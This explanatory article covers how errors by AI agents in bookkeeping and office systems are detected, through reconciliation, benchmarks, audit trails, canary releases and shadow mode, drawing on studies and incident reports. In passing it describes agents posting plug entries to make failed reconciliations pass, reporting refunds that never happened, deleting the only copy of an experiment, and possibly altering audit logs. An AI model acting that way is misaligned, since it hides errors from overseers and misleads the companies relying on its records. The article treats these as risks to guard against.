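How soon reconciliation detects an error depends mostly on how often someone does it. If errors occur evenly through the month and a clerk reconciles on the last day, the average detection delay is about 15 days. A daily comparison detects an error within about a day of the payment. OpenAI says its finance team is aiming for a "zero-day close", in which managers always have a reconciled and traceable view of the company's finances.

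The bank statement is useful in the second case because the repair firm decided how much to collect. If the company instead paid the amount in its ledger, €2,100 would leave the bank and the two records would match, because the payment would be based on the agent's entry. The company would then need a statement from the supplier to find the mistake.

### Errors that balance

A company can easily add other invariants. A supplier may use each invoice number only once, the net amount plus tax must equal the total, and nobody may post to a month that the accountants have closed. Such rules can be very reliable. *Pacioli*, a small open-source project, is writing the rules of double-entry bookkeeping in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The project separates "verified mechanics" from "curated judgment". Classifying a purchase as repairs or equipment is a matter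 of judgment, so proving that the entries balance does not help with it.

Agents often have to choose which account a transaction belongs in. Hapke, Pu and colleagues at Digits, which sells accounting software, tested 19 general-purpose models on 17,792 real transactions, and none classified more than 73% correctly. In a post on its latest benchmark, Digits accepts that leading models may now match people at this task. Digits ran both tests and sells a competing product. Even an agent that is right 95% of the time will put three of every 60 invoices in the wrong account, and all three entries will still balance.

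A reconciliation can also succeed because an amount is missing from both records. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a task set in an invented law firm that pays certain costs for its clients and recovers them later. The firm should record these advances as an asset. An agent had to compare the firm's list of advances with the matching account in its books. Both showed $0.00, and the agent reported that they agreed.

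The firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 in outside lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense. The agent found the bills but did not open the document that allowed the firm to recover the money. It took the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing. To find the error, it needed to search the expense accounts for costs that belonged elsewhere.

### Keeping the books for months

Errors in accounts accumulate because each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance. Penrose, a group of AI researchers, measured this in AccountingBench, which used a year of data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. AI models had to close the books each month, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified accountant.

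Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes results showing that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before establishing what the source data meant, and then struggled to correct them. Once the books contained errors, the models' reasoning became confused and they stopped trying to repair the books, which led to further errors.

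An unexplained difference between the books and the bank makes the next reconciliation harder. If an agent leaves a difference of €5,000 in January, the books will disagree with the bank by €5,000 in February even if the agent makes no new mistake. A new €5,000 error in the opposite direction would make the totals agree. Reconciliation works as a monthly check only if someone explains every difference before the next month's work begins.

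An agent with permission to post entries can also make a failed reconciliation pass by adding an entry for the missing amount, which accountants call a plug. This turns a visible error into a silent one, so a company should require a source document for every correction and have someone other than the agent approve it.

AccountingBench dates from 2025, and newer models still make many mistakes. In 2026, Benchek and colleagues tested nine models on 160 tasks at ten invented companies, each task covering the end of a single month. The best model, Claude-Fable-5, met 56.4% of the experts' criteria overall and 59.4% in reconciliation tasks. Every model attempted each task eight times, and none fully solved more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts.

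These results cannot show whether agents have improved since AccountingBench, because the tasks and scoring differ. Benchek and colleagues also selected tasks on which three earlier models had done badly, so the scores are lower than they would be for ordinary work.

None of the 74 classified failures involved tool use, and reasoning errors were the most common kind. In one case, Claude-Fable-5 mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The entry for that transfer can still balance, so a check that the accounts balance can miss the error.

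*FinBalance* (2026) tested six models on combining several documents into a balance sheet, and the best got the whole sheet right in 46% of cases. The benchmark also ran each model's entries through a fixed ledger program, which revealed a gap between the entries and the balance sheets the models had written. A company can avoid this error by letting ordinary software calculate every total.

Agents that keep records in their own notes make more basic errors. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), they most often omitted transactions, but they also duplicated some and invented others. One set of notes included a sandwich payment that nobody had mentioned. Accounts can still balance when they include a duplicated or invented payment, so someone has to compare the notes with the original conversation or receipts.

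### When a data source answers a different question

An agent that posts invoices also reads data, for example to find out how many of a supplier's invoices are unpaid. It usually does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. If the agent names the filter `state` when the API expects `status`, some APIs ignore the filter and return the total number of invoices, with the code 200, which means success.

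*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested 15 public research APIs, such as databases of scientific papers and genes, with deliberate mistakes of this kind. Ten returned the unfiltered count for at least one plausible but wrong filter name, and the largest count was 691 times too high. Six of 14 APIs returned fewer records than requested, without an error, when the request exceeded their page limit. Three ignored a filter if its value contained a typo. In total, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent fault. The researchers chose the mistakes, so the results do not show how often agents make them.

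A program can detect an ignored filter by asking two more questions. Every invoice is either unpaid or not unpaid, so

*unpaid invoices + all other invoices = all invoices.*

If there are 400 invoices and the filter works, the two filtered counts might be 60 and 340, which add up to 400. If the API ignores the filter, both counts are 400 and add up to 800. The check doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it only works if every invoice has a payment status and the data does not change between queries.

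The researchers then gave agents counting tasks on a catalogue of 400 records and introduced faults into the service. They ran seven openly available models and, later, three versions of GPT-5.6. The table shows how often the agent reported a wrong number in runs with a fault.

| Protection | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
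| The agent receives a warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning, and the agent may say that it cannot determine the count | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| A program withholds the suspect number | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

The open models did detect the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still gave a number, probably because they treated any number as better than none. Permission to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the rate ranged from zero for one model to 59% for another. Without evidence of a fault, a prompt that urged caution made almost no difference, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

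This is the paper's argument for taking the decision away from the model. The harness, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, can run the check and block any number that fails. The outcome then depends much less on which model the company uses or how the instructions are worded.

The harness prevented wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. Among runs with a fault, correct answers from the open models fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the other runs ended with "cannot be determined". On tasks without a fault, accuracy stayed at 84.9%. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, agents without protection would answer about 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With the harness, they would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. That is probably a good trade for supplier payments if a clerk has time to handle the unanswered cases.

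The check cannot catch a wrong answer that satisfies the rule. A search for the supplier "Hart" may also count invoices from "Hartmann", and the matching and non-matching invoices will still add up to the total. On six new kinds of fault, the harness reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, while correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

Two other remedies created new risks. One program tried to recalculate suspect counts in a different way, and in the test with the new faults it labelled 49 wrong numbers as verified. Another sent every request twice, which did not help with lasting faults and repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average.

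In tests on nine real APIs, agents using the open models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs when the documentation contained one wrong filter name. The simplest check, a program that only compared filter names with the API's published list, cut this to 21.0%, about the same as the full set of checks. The results for frontier models need confirmation, because those runs took place on the internal platform of Genentech, a biotechnology company that does not allow the researchers to release the logs.

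### Documents that change with every edit

A company can enforce rules on records in a database, but many records are in ordinary files, which accept any text an agent writes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much damage models do to such files when they edit them repeatedly.

The researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography, and wrote pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first. In one pair, the model splits the ledger of a non-profit organisation, Hack Club, into a file for each type of expense, and then merges the files in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger, so the researchers did not need to write a correct answer for every task. The model handles the two steps in separate sessions, so it cannot rely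 on its memory of the original.

After each round trip, a program scored the document's similarity to the original from 0 to 100, using rules specific to the field. In recipes, for example, reordering the ingredients did not lower the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 did. Each model made ten round trips, or 20 edits.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
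|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The first three models lost about 25% on average, and all 19 models in the study lost about 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 models preserved almost perfectly.

About 80% of the damage came from round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points, rather than from small, regular losses. For GPT 5.4, 55% of runs had at least one such failure within 20 edits. Carefully checking the first few edits and finding no errors therefore gives little reason to trust the later ones.

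In the stronger models, most of the damage came from altered rather than deleted content. Counting the entries in the merged ledger would miss most of these errors. Comparing the sum of all amounts before and after the edit would reveal a changed payment but not a changed name. If an edit should only rearrange the file, a program can find both kinds of change by comparing every entry with the original. An edit meant to change content needs a more specific rule, such as "only these 12 entries may change".

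Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code. With these tools, the models scored about six points lower on average. They could have changed a few lines with a short program but more often wrote the files out themselves. The researchers used a basic harness and note that a better one might change the result. Scores were also much lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and 59.9 on documents ten times as long.

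Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the study as a controlled evaluation of how well information survives. Few office workers split and merge the same ledger ten times, so the 25% figure is not a forecast for a normal working week. Models are also improving quickly, and GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 are only 16 months apart.

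Newer models still make related mistakes. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) tested twelve models on deleting specified code without changing anything else. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 79.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 74.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it usually removed the right code but also deleted too much or edited something else. The study covers only code, but it is a reason for caution before asking an agent to remove its own wrong entries from a ledger, and whoever removes them needs an exact list of what changed.

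### What an audit trail has to record

Eight weeks after the agent entered the repair as equipment, an accountant reads the equipment list and sees a printer that the company never bought. By then the agent has posted 2,400 invoices, 60 on each of 40 working days. Without a useful audit trail, somebody may have to compare each entry with its original invoice.

The trail shows that the company changed the agent's instructions on the day of the mistake. Since then, the agent has posted 130 entries to the equipment account. A clerk can check those entries first and correct the wrong ones with reversing entries, which leave the originals visible. This is possible only if the trail records when the instructions changed and which entries the agent posted.

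| What the trail records | Example | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new value | No entry before; afterwards €1,200 under office equipment | Restore the earlier state |
| Source | A stored copy of the repair firm's invoice | Check the entry against the evidence |
| Agent version | The model, its standing instructions and its tools on that day | Find other entries by the same version |
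| Instruction | "Post today's supplier invoices" | Tell a misunderstood request from a wrong one |
| Approval | Automatic, because the amount was under €2,000 | See whether a person ever looked at the entry |

The third row needs more than a name such as "invoice agent", because a company may replace the model or edit the instructions without changing the agent's name, and errors may begin on the day it does so. The trail should also keep a copy of the source, because the original file may move or change. The company needs to record which programs read the data, as well as which changed it, so that it can find the reports and letters that used a wrong entry.

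The database or the harness should write the audit trail from the change it actually made, because an agent's own description is not reliable enough. In Advani's study of customer-service agents, some agents reported refunds that did not exist in the airline's database. An agent's stated reason for an entry can still be useful, but the trail should label it as the agent's statement.

An agent that could edit the audit trail might damage it by accident, like the programming agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space. It might also change an old value to make a failed reconciliation pass, which would remove both the error message and the evidence of the original error. For the same reason, the agent should not be able to switch logging off.

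The simplest protection is to let the agent's account post entries but not change the log, and to store the log on a separate system. A company can also link the log's lines by having the logging program calculate a short code, called a hash, from each line and include it in the next one. If someone later alters a line, its hash no longer matches the copy in the following line. A person with full control of the log could recalculate every hash, so the company should regularly save the latest one somewhere else.

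Even a complete and protected audit trail contains any wrong values the agent entered. It proves that the agent posted €1,200 to office equipment at a certain time, but somebody still has to find out that the company bought no printer.

### The Post Office Horizon case

People can also refuse to believe a clear sign of an error. From 1999, the British Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by ICL/Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. It involved no AI agents. The subpostmasters who ran the branches reported unexplained shortfalls in their accounts, and many repaid the missing money themselves.

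A shortfall means Horizon's figure for a branch is higher than the cash and stock the branch can account for. Comparing the two revealed the difference, as reconciliation should, but a difference does not show which record is wrong. The Post Office treated Horizon as correct and held the subpostmasters responsible.

The Post Office had reasons to doubt the system from the start. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry’s expert IT witness ‘troubled’ by his findings* reports evidence from Charles Cipione, the public inquiry's IT expert, that the Post Office and Fujitsu knew before the roll-out of a fault affecting the integrity of the accounting data. They went ahead without a fix and relied on extra procedures to deal with the consequences. They later closed the issue, but Cipione could not tell from the documents whether anyone had solved it.

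When subpostmasters complained, the Post Office also told them that no one else was having problems. One unexplained shortfall may be a theft or a counting mistake, but similar shortfalls in hundreds of branches point to a common cause. A company that lets an agent change customer accounts should therefore collect disputed entries in one place and compare them. Someone who is not responsible for the agent should investigate them, and both sides of each dispute should have access to the audit trail.

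The Post Office did not admit the errors until a High Court case that ended in December 2019, about 20 years after the roll-out began. In terms of the timing condition, the response took far longer than the detection. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that a number of senior and more junior employees knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office used that version until 2010.

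Courts across the United Kingdom wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* instead reports about 1,000 prosecutions, 50 to 60 of which did not lead to a conviction. Some 236 people went to prison. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what they suffered.

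Operation Olympos, the national police investigation into the scandal, began in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that detectives have interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and hold eight million documents. They hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warn that this could take up to five years longer without twice as many investigators.

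## Staged rollout, canary release and shadow mode

Tests and reconciliation help people find errors, while staged release limits how many customers or records an error can reach before anyone finds it. If a company first uses a faulty new invoicing program for 1% of its customers, the other 99% keep receiving correct invoices while the company monitors the results.

In a canary release, engineers give a change to a small share of users or data and compare the results with those from the rest before going further. A staged rollout then extends the change to larger and larger shares. The bake time is how long engineers observe a partial release before they extend it. In shadow mode, the new system runs on real inputs, but nobody acts on its outputs.

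| Method | Exposure | Comparison | Bake time | Reason to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary release | A small share of real users or records | New version against old version over the same period | Usually hours to a day | The new version fails much more often or responds much more slowly |
| Staged rollout | Growing shares, for example 10%, 50% and 100% | The same, with subtler measures as the numbers grow | A separate wait at each stage | A measure crosses its limit at any stage |
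| Shadow mode | Nobody | The new system's outputs against those of a person or the old system | As long as the engineers like | Too many differences that count against the new system |

Staged rollout, canary release and shadow mode all depend on errors showing up while someone is still comparing results. A crash shows up within seconds, but a wrong customer address may go unnoticed until a letter is returned three weeks later.

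### Google's canary procedure

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance on running online services, defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground because gas affected them before it affected people. For a web service, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. The release software installs the new version on a few servers and sends them 5% of the requests. These servers are the canary, and the rest are the control.
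2. Monitoring software records failures and response times separately for the two groups.
3. At the end of the bake time, a program compares the groups.
4. If the canary does much worse, the program pauses the release, restores the old version or calls an engineer. Otherwise the new version gets a larger share.

In Google's example, the new version fails 20% of its requests. If the canary receives 5% of traffic, 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of all requests fail. An engineer who looks only at the overall failure rate might mistake that 1% for ordinary noise, so the monitoring has to track the canary's failure rate separately.

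Google recommends using perhaps a dozen measures at most, and preferring those that reflect problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor load is less useful because it can rise without affecting anyone. Engineers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore the canary or switch it off. Spinnaker, a release program that Netflix and Google built, scores how the canary compares with the current version. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends starting with a pass threshold of 95 and a "marginal" threshold of 75, then adjusting both by experiment.

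The control group has to run at the same time as the canary. If a company replaces the old version completely on a Monday and compares the results with the weekend's, it may mistake a difference between weekdays and weekends for an effect of the new version.

Choosing the bake time is harder. The canary needs enough requests, of enough kinds, to represent normal use, and it should run at a busy time because some faults appear only under heavy load. But Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, so a company that follows this advice and releases every day cannot hold each canary for a week. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives a few hours to a day as the usual duration. A canary that short can reveal a fivefold increase in crashes, but not subtle changes.

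For slow jobs such as video encoding, Google says the canary should last at least as long as one complete unit of work. This rule makes canaries slow for some office agents. If an agent closes a company's books once a month, the canary must last at least a month, and it still produces only one result for each set of books.

The navigation app company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice, according to *Canary analysis* by Davidovich and Chamley. This is the company's own estimate, and one of the writers works there. It also implies that canary releases would not prevent the other three quarters of incidents.

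### Shadow mode in cars

Carmakers can try out a driving system on public roads without letting it steer. In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International in February 2018, Tesla said it ran features in the background of hundreds of thousands of customers' cars "without actuating vehicle controls". Tesla could then compare the features with its existing driver assistance system, Autopilot, and with what the drivers did.

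This adds no danger, because the new system cannot move the car. For the same reason, the recording cannot show what would have happened if it had. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the shadow system decides to slow down by 2 metres per second every second, while the driver keeps going. After three seconds, a car that had obeyed the system would be

*½ × 2 × 3² = 9 metres*

behind the real one. The cameras still show the view from the real car. The driver behind might have braked, changed lanes or run into the slower car, but no recording contains a reaction to something that did not happen.

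Wang (2021) studied how to keep such a test valid for longer in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*. A virtual car receives the real car's sensor data and drives alongside the real car in a computer model. Once the two cars' positions differ, software has to recalculate where the surrounding objects are relative to the virtual car. The method therefore runs each virtual car for only a limited time.

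Engineers can also simulate how other people might have reacted. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses simulations to estimate what would have happened if test drivers had not taken over from the automated system. It warns that these simulations predict what could have happened, not exactly what would have happened. Collisions are especially hard to predict because they are rare and often involve unusual behaviour by someone on the road.

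Researchers call a test on recordings "open-loop". In a "closed-loop" test, the system's actions change what it sees next. *DriveE2E* (2025) lists efficiency, simplicity and real traffic as advantages of open-loop tests, and the lack of interaction as a limitation. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests of dangerous situations in which systems that did well on recordings did not keep that advantage in closed-loop driving. It adds that a system trained to copy human drivers makes more and more errors once it leaves the situations those drivers were in. Shadow mode cannot reveal this weakness, because a human is driving and the system's errors never change the car's situation.

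### Shadow mode for software agents

Google calls the software equivalent "traffic teeing". The service answers each request as usual and sends a copy to the new version, whose answers it discards. This tests the new version on realistic requests, but it does not adequately reveal risks in systems that store information. For example, if both versions share a cache of recent answers, the second version to look up an answer finds it already there and looks faster than it is.

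The problem is worse for an agent whose job is to change what a system stores. Suppose a support agent in shadow mode reads a complaint about a missing parcel and decides to ask for the delivery address. The clerk handling the case asks for the order number instead, and the customer supplies it. The agent's question never gets an answer, so engineers can compare the agent with the clerk only on the first step. Similarly, if the agent tries to issue a refund, the test software has to block it and return a made-up confirmation, and the agent then bases its later steps on that confirmation.

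Shadow mode also removes the delayed evidence of an error. If an agent suggests a wrong address and nobody saves it, no letter goes to the wrong place and no customer complains, however long the test lasts. People can find the mistake only by comparing the suggestion with the clerk's entry. The comparison works well if the clerk was right and someone examines every difference.

### What a canary misses when errors appear late

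Suppose a new version of an agent updates customer addresses and gets 1 in 2,000 wrong. The canary handles 1,000 addresses. The chance that it includes at least one wrong address is

*1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 39%.*

About six canaries in ten therefore contain no error at all, and no amount of watching would reveal one.

An error that is present still has to show. Here it shows when the post office returns a letter, on average 21 days after the agent changed the address. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, the share of errors that have appeared after *t* days is

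*1 − e^(−t/21),*

which is about 4.7% after one day. The chance of seeing at least one error by then is

*1 − (1 − 0.047/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 2.3%.*

Simply multiplying 39% by 4.7% gives 1.8%, which is too low because some canaries contain more than one error.

A clean result after one day is therefore very weak evidence against this fault. A manager who initially saw a 50% chance that the new version contained it should lower that estimate only to 49.4%.

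The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the canary's addresses resemble all the others, and that the agent changes all 1,000 at the start. It also assumes that someone recognises the first returned letter as the new version's mistake, which is optimistic because the old version will have caused some returned letters too. The exponential distribution is also optimistic because it lets a few errors appear almost immediately. If no letter can come back in less than a week, a one-day canary would detect no errors. Errors may also cluster, for example in one country's addresses, in which case a canary may well contain several or none.

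With the same assumptions, longer bake times and larger canaries give these results:

| Bake time | Errors that have appeared | Chance of seeing one with 1,000 addresses | With 10,000 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.7% | 2.3% | 21% |
| 7 days | 28% | 13% | 76% |
| 21 days | 63% | 27% | 96% |
| 63 days | 95% | 38% | 99% |

With 1,000 addresses, waiting longer can never raise the chance of seeing an error above 39%, because the other 61% of canaries that size contain no wrong addresses. A larger canary raises this limit but does more damage if the version is faulty, with an average of five wrong addresses instead of 0.5. Even with the larger canary, the company has to wait about three weeks to be reasonably sure of seeing an error.

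An early proxy measure, which can be taken soon and tends to accompany the later harm, can replace some of the waiting. For example, the company could look up each new address in a postal directory on the same day. If that exposes 60% of the wrong addresses, the chance of seeing an error after one day rises from 2.3% to 27% with 1,000 addresses, which would otherwise take three weeks. With 10,000 addresses, it rises from 21% to about 95%. The directory cannot detect a real address where the customer does not live, so those errors still take weeks to appear.

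### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. On 19 July 2024, it distributed a configuration file that crashed computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, though many of them ran critical services.

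CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a latent defect in an earlier version of the program. The company had defined a new detection feature with 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. The program looked for the missing value only if the configuration required something specific in the 21st field. All the test files and the first configurations sent to customers accepted anything in that field, so the defect did no harm at first.

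The new file required a specific value in the 21st field. The program tried to read a value that was not there, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's validation software had approved the file because it also expected 21 values.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. That is quick for people, but a computer that had received the file crashed the next time Windows sent the program a certain kind of message, too soon for anyone to save it. Only limiting how many machines received the file could have helped.

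CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff, then early adopters, then everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The configuration files did not go through these stages. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. To detect the crashes in such a canary release, CrowdStrike would have had to count machines that stopped reporting, since a crashed computer may not be able to send an error message.

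However, the staged release of the program itself had not exposed the defect. The defective version became generally available on 28 February, 142 days before the crash, and no configuration used the 21st field during that time. Four earlier configurations had worked, and CrowdStrike lists these successes among its reasons for trusting the new ones. A canary release of the new file would have exposed the defect within minutes because the file triggered it. Without such a file, a canary release of the program could have run for four months without exposing the defect.

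CrowdStrike has since begun releasing configuration files in stages, with extra time after each stage for problems to appear, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. None of them caused a general outage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates:

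| Fault | Began | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers to about 0.8% of requests to one model, later up to 16% | Fix on 4 September, fully installed by 18 September |
| A wrong setting disturbed text generation | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A change exposed a defect in a compiler | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next piece of text | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

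Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and spot checks and releases changes to small canary groups first, but these precautions did not stop the faults. The company says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation, and the company did not start investigating until late in the month. Privacy rules protecting users' conversations also limited what engineers could examine.

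A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is hard to find by measuring average quality. Suppose users normally rate 5% of answers as bad, and misdirecting a request raises the chance of a bad rating by ten percentage points. The overall share of answers rated bad then rises from 5% to 5.08%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, a company would need more than a million rated answers in each of the canary and control groups.

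A specific check needs far fewer. For example, Thai characters almost never belong in an answer to an English question, so a few of them are enough to stop a release. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Like the postal directory, the test is an early proxy that works for one kind of error, and it would not have detected a request sent to the wrong server.

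The misrouting also grew without a new release of the model. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed requests sent more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, two days later, the fault affected 16% of requests to the model, 20 times the original share. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. A canary of this change would have helped only if someone had compared the quality of the answers as well as the load on the servers.

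### Changes to a coding agent in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three changes that had made its programming agent, Claude Code, worse for some users. The changes stayed in place for 34, 15 and 4 days.

The longest-lasting problem came from a deliberate choice. To shorten waiting times, the company reduced how much the model reasoned by default, then reversed the change after users complained. Internal tests had shown a slight loss of quality, so this was a mistake of judgement rather than a silent error.

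The 15-day fault was much harder to notice. Anthropic meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every later turn. The agent kept working but lost track of why it had done things, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff. An unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions, and the engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

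This bug takes effect only after a session has been idle for an hour, so a short test of fresh sessions could not reveal it. But Anthropic believes the bug also made requests more expensive to process, which would explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner. If the company had compared the cost of resumed sessions in a canary group and a control group, it might have noticed the difference before users reported symptoms.

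The 4-day fault came from an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in one test. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and soak periods (bake time) for any change that might make the model's work worse. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, who is outside Anthropic, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but her method suggests that a canary release could usefully measure how often an agent reads files before changing them. A program can count this without determining whether the changes are correct.

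### Agent-written code and new agent versions

A company can use staged releases for the code an agent writes or for a new version of the agent, but the two need different measures.

Once an agent has written a program and someone has merged it, the program no longer depends on the agent. The canary runs the same code that every customer will later get, so Google's procedure applies unchanged. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, recommends canaries as one protection against faulty AI-written code. At their company, CloudKitchens, more than 80% of service releases go through a canary. Dauginis and Chen had not yet seen code quality fall, which they attribute to careful human inspection.

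A one-day canary mostly catches faults with quick effects. If security flaws last about four years on average, as Alexopoulos and colleagues found, only about 0.07% of a program's flaws would be discovered during that day.

A change to an agent or its permissions can create a new version. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies among the parts of a release. A company that edits one sentence of an agent's instructions therefore has a new version to release in stages, even though no code has changed.

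The practice for agents that talk to customers resembles Google's. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes sending 1–5% of traffic to new versions while monitoring measures such as the rates of errors and handoffs to humans. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds unusual patterns of tool calls as a reason to roll back. For example, if the old version opened the contract before 90% of its changes and the new one does so before only 40%, an engineer can stop the release before anyone finds a wrong record.

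Agents that change records need more caution, because stopping the canary brings back the old version but leaves the altered records in place. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that shadow mode, or a mode in which the agent needs approval to act, may suit these agents better than live operation. The paper treats an ordinary canary as sufficient for an agent that only reads and summarises. In either case, someone must set the stop condition in advance and have the authority to stop the release. The operators should also record how much work the new version did and any corrections they made afterwards. If the agent modifies itself during the canary, each modified agent normally counts as a new version, because the earlier observations were made before the change.

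The company also has to keep the two versions from affecting each other. Google warns that a canary can affect its control group when they share data. If the new version enters a wrong tax number for a supplier and the old version uses it for the next invoice, both groups get worse and the comparison doesn't reveal the error. Assigning each supplier, rather than each invoice, to one version reduces this risk.

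Google's canary method suits services that receive thousands of requests a minute, but many offices have too little work for it. A company that posts 60 invoices a day and gives 5% of them to a new version tests it on three a day, or 60 in a month of 20 working days. If an error affects 1 invoice in 2,000, the chance that it appears among those 60 is about 3%.

Such a company can learn more by replaying old invoices. If the new version processes 2,400 invoices from earlier in the year in a test copy of the accounts, it has about a 70% chance of getting at least one wrong, and a program can compare every entry with the one in the books. The comparison is more reliable with older entries than with last week's. If errors take 21 days on average to appear, about 95% of those in entries older than 63 days have already been found, and the staff have had a chance to correct them. However, the replay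 cannot include kinds of invoice that the company has never received.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* cites one earlier work whose rollout order fits this well. The order starts with replay, moves to an isolated environment and then to a canary, and requires an independent review before wider release.

Live work keeps changing even after the last stage of a rollout. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that a version tested on earlier work may perform poorly on current work. A company that expects errors to surface after weeks could keep a small share of its suppliers on the old version for two months after the rollout. When the first complaints arrive, it can check whether they come mostly from suppliers that the new version handles.

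## Human review after the work is done

A company can ask an employee to check an agent's finished work for mistakes without waiting for complaints. People found most of the recorded incidents in Wu's assistant this way, but the record leaves out the errors they overlooked. In the driving experiments, the drifting car drew the driver's attention, whereas a reviewer with a plausible invoice or a tidy code change has to search for an error that may not be there.

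To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need material in which they already know the errors, usually because they planted them.

### How many errors inspectors find

*Thinking is Bad* (2008) compares detection rates from several kinds of checking. In all of them, people looked at every word, statement or formula.

| Task | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Proofreading, a misspelling that is not a word | 85–95% |
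| Proofreading, a misspelling that forms another word | About 70% |
| Inspecting a spreadsheet alone | 50–60% |
| Inspecting program code alone | 40–60% |
| Inspecting program code in a group | 70–80% |

People find fewer errors when the errors look like correct work. Agents rarely misspell words, so most of their mistakes are probably of this harder-to-find kind.

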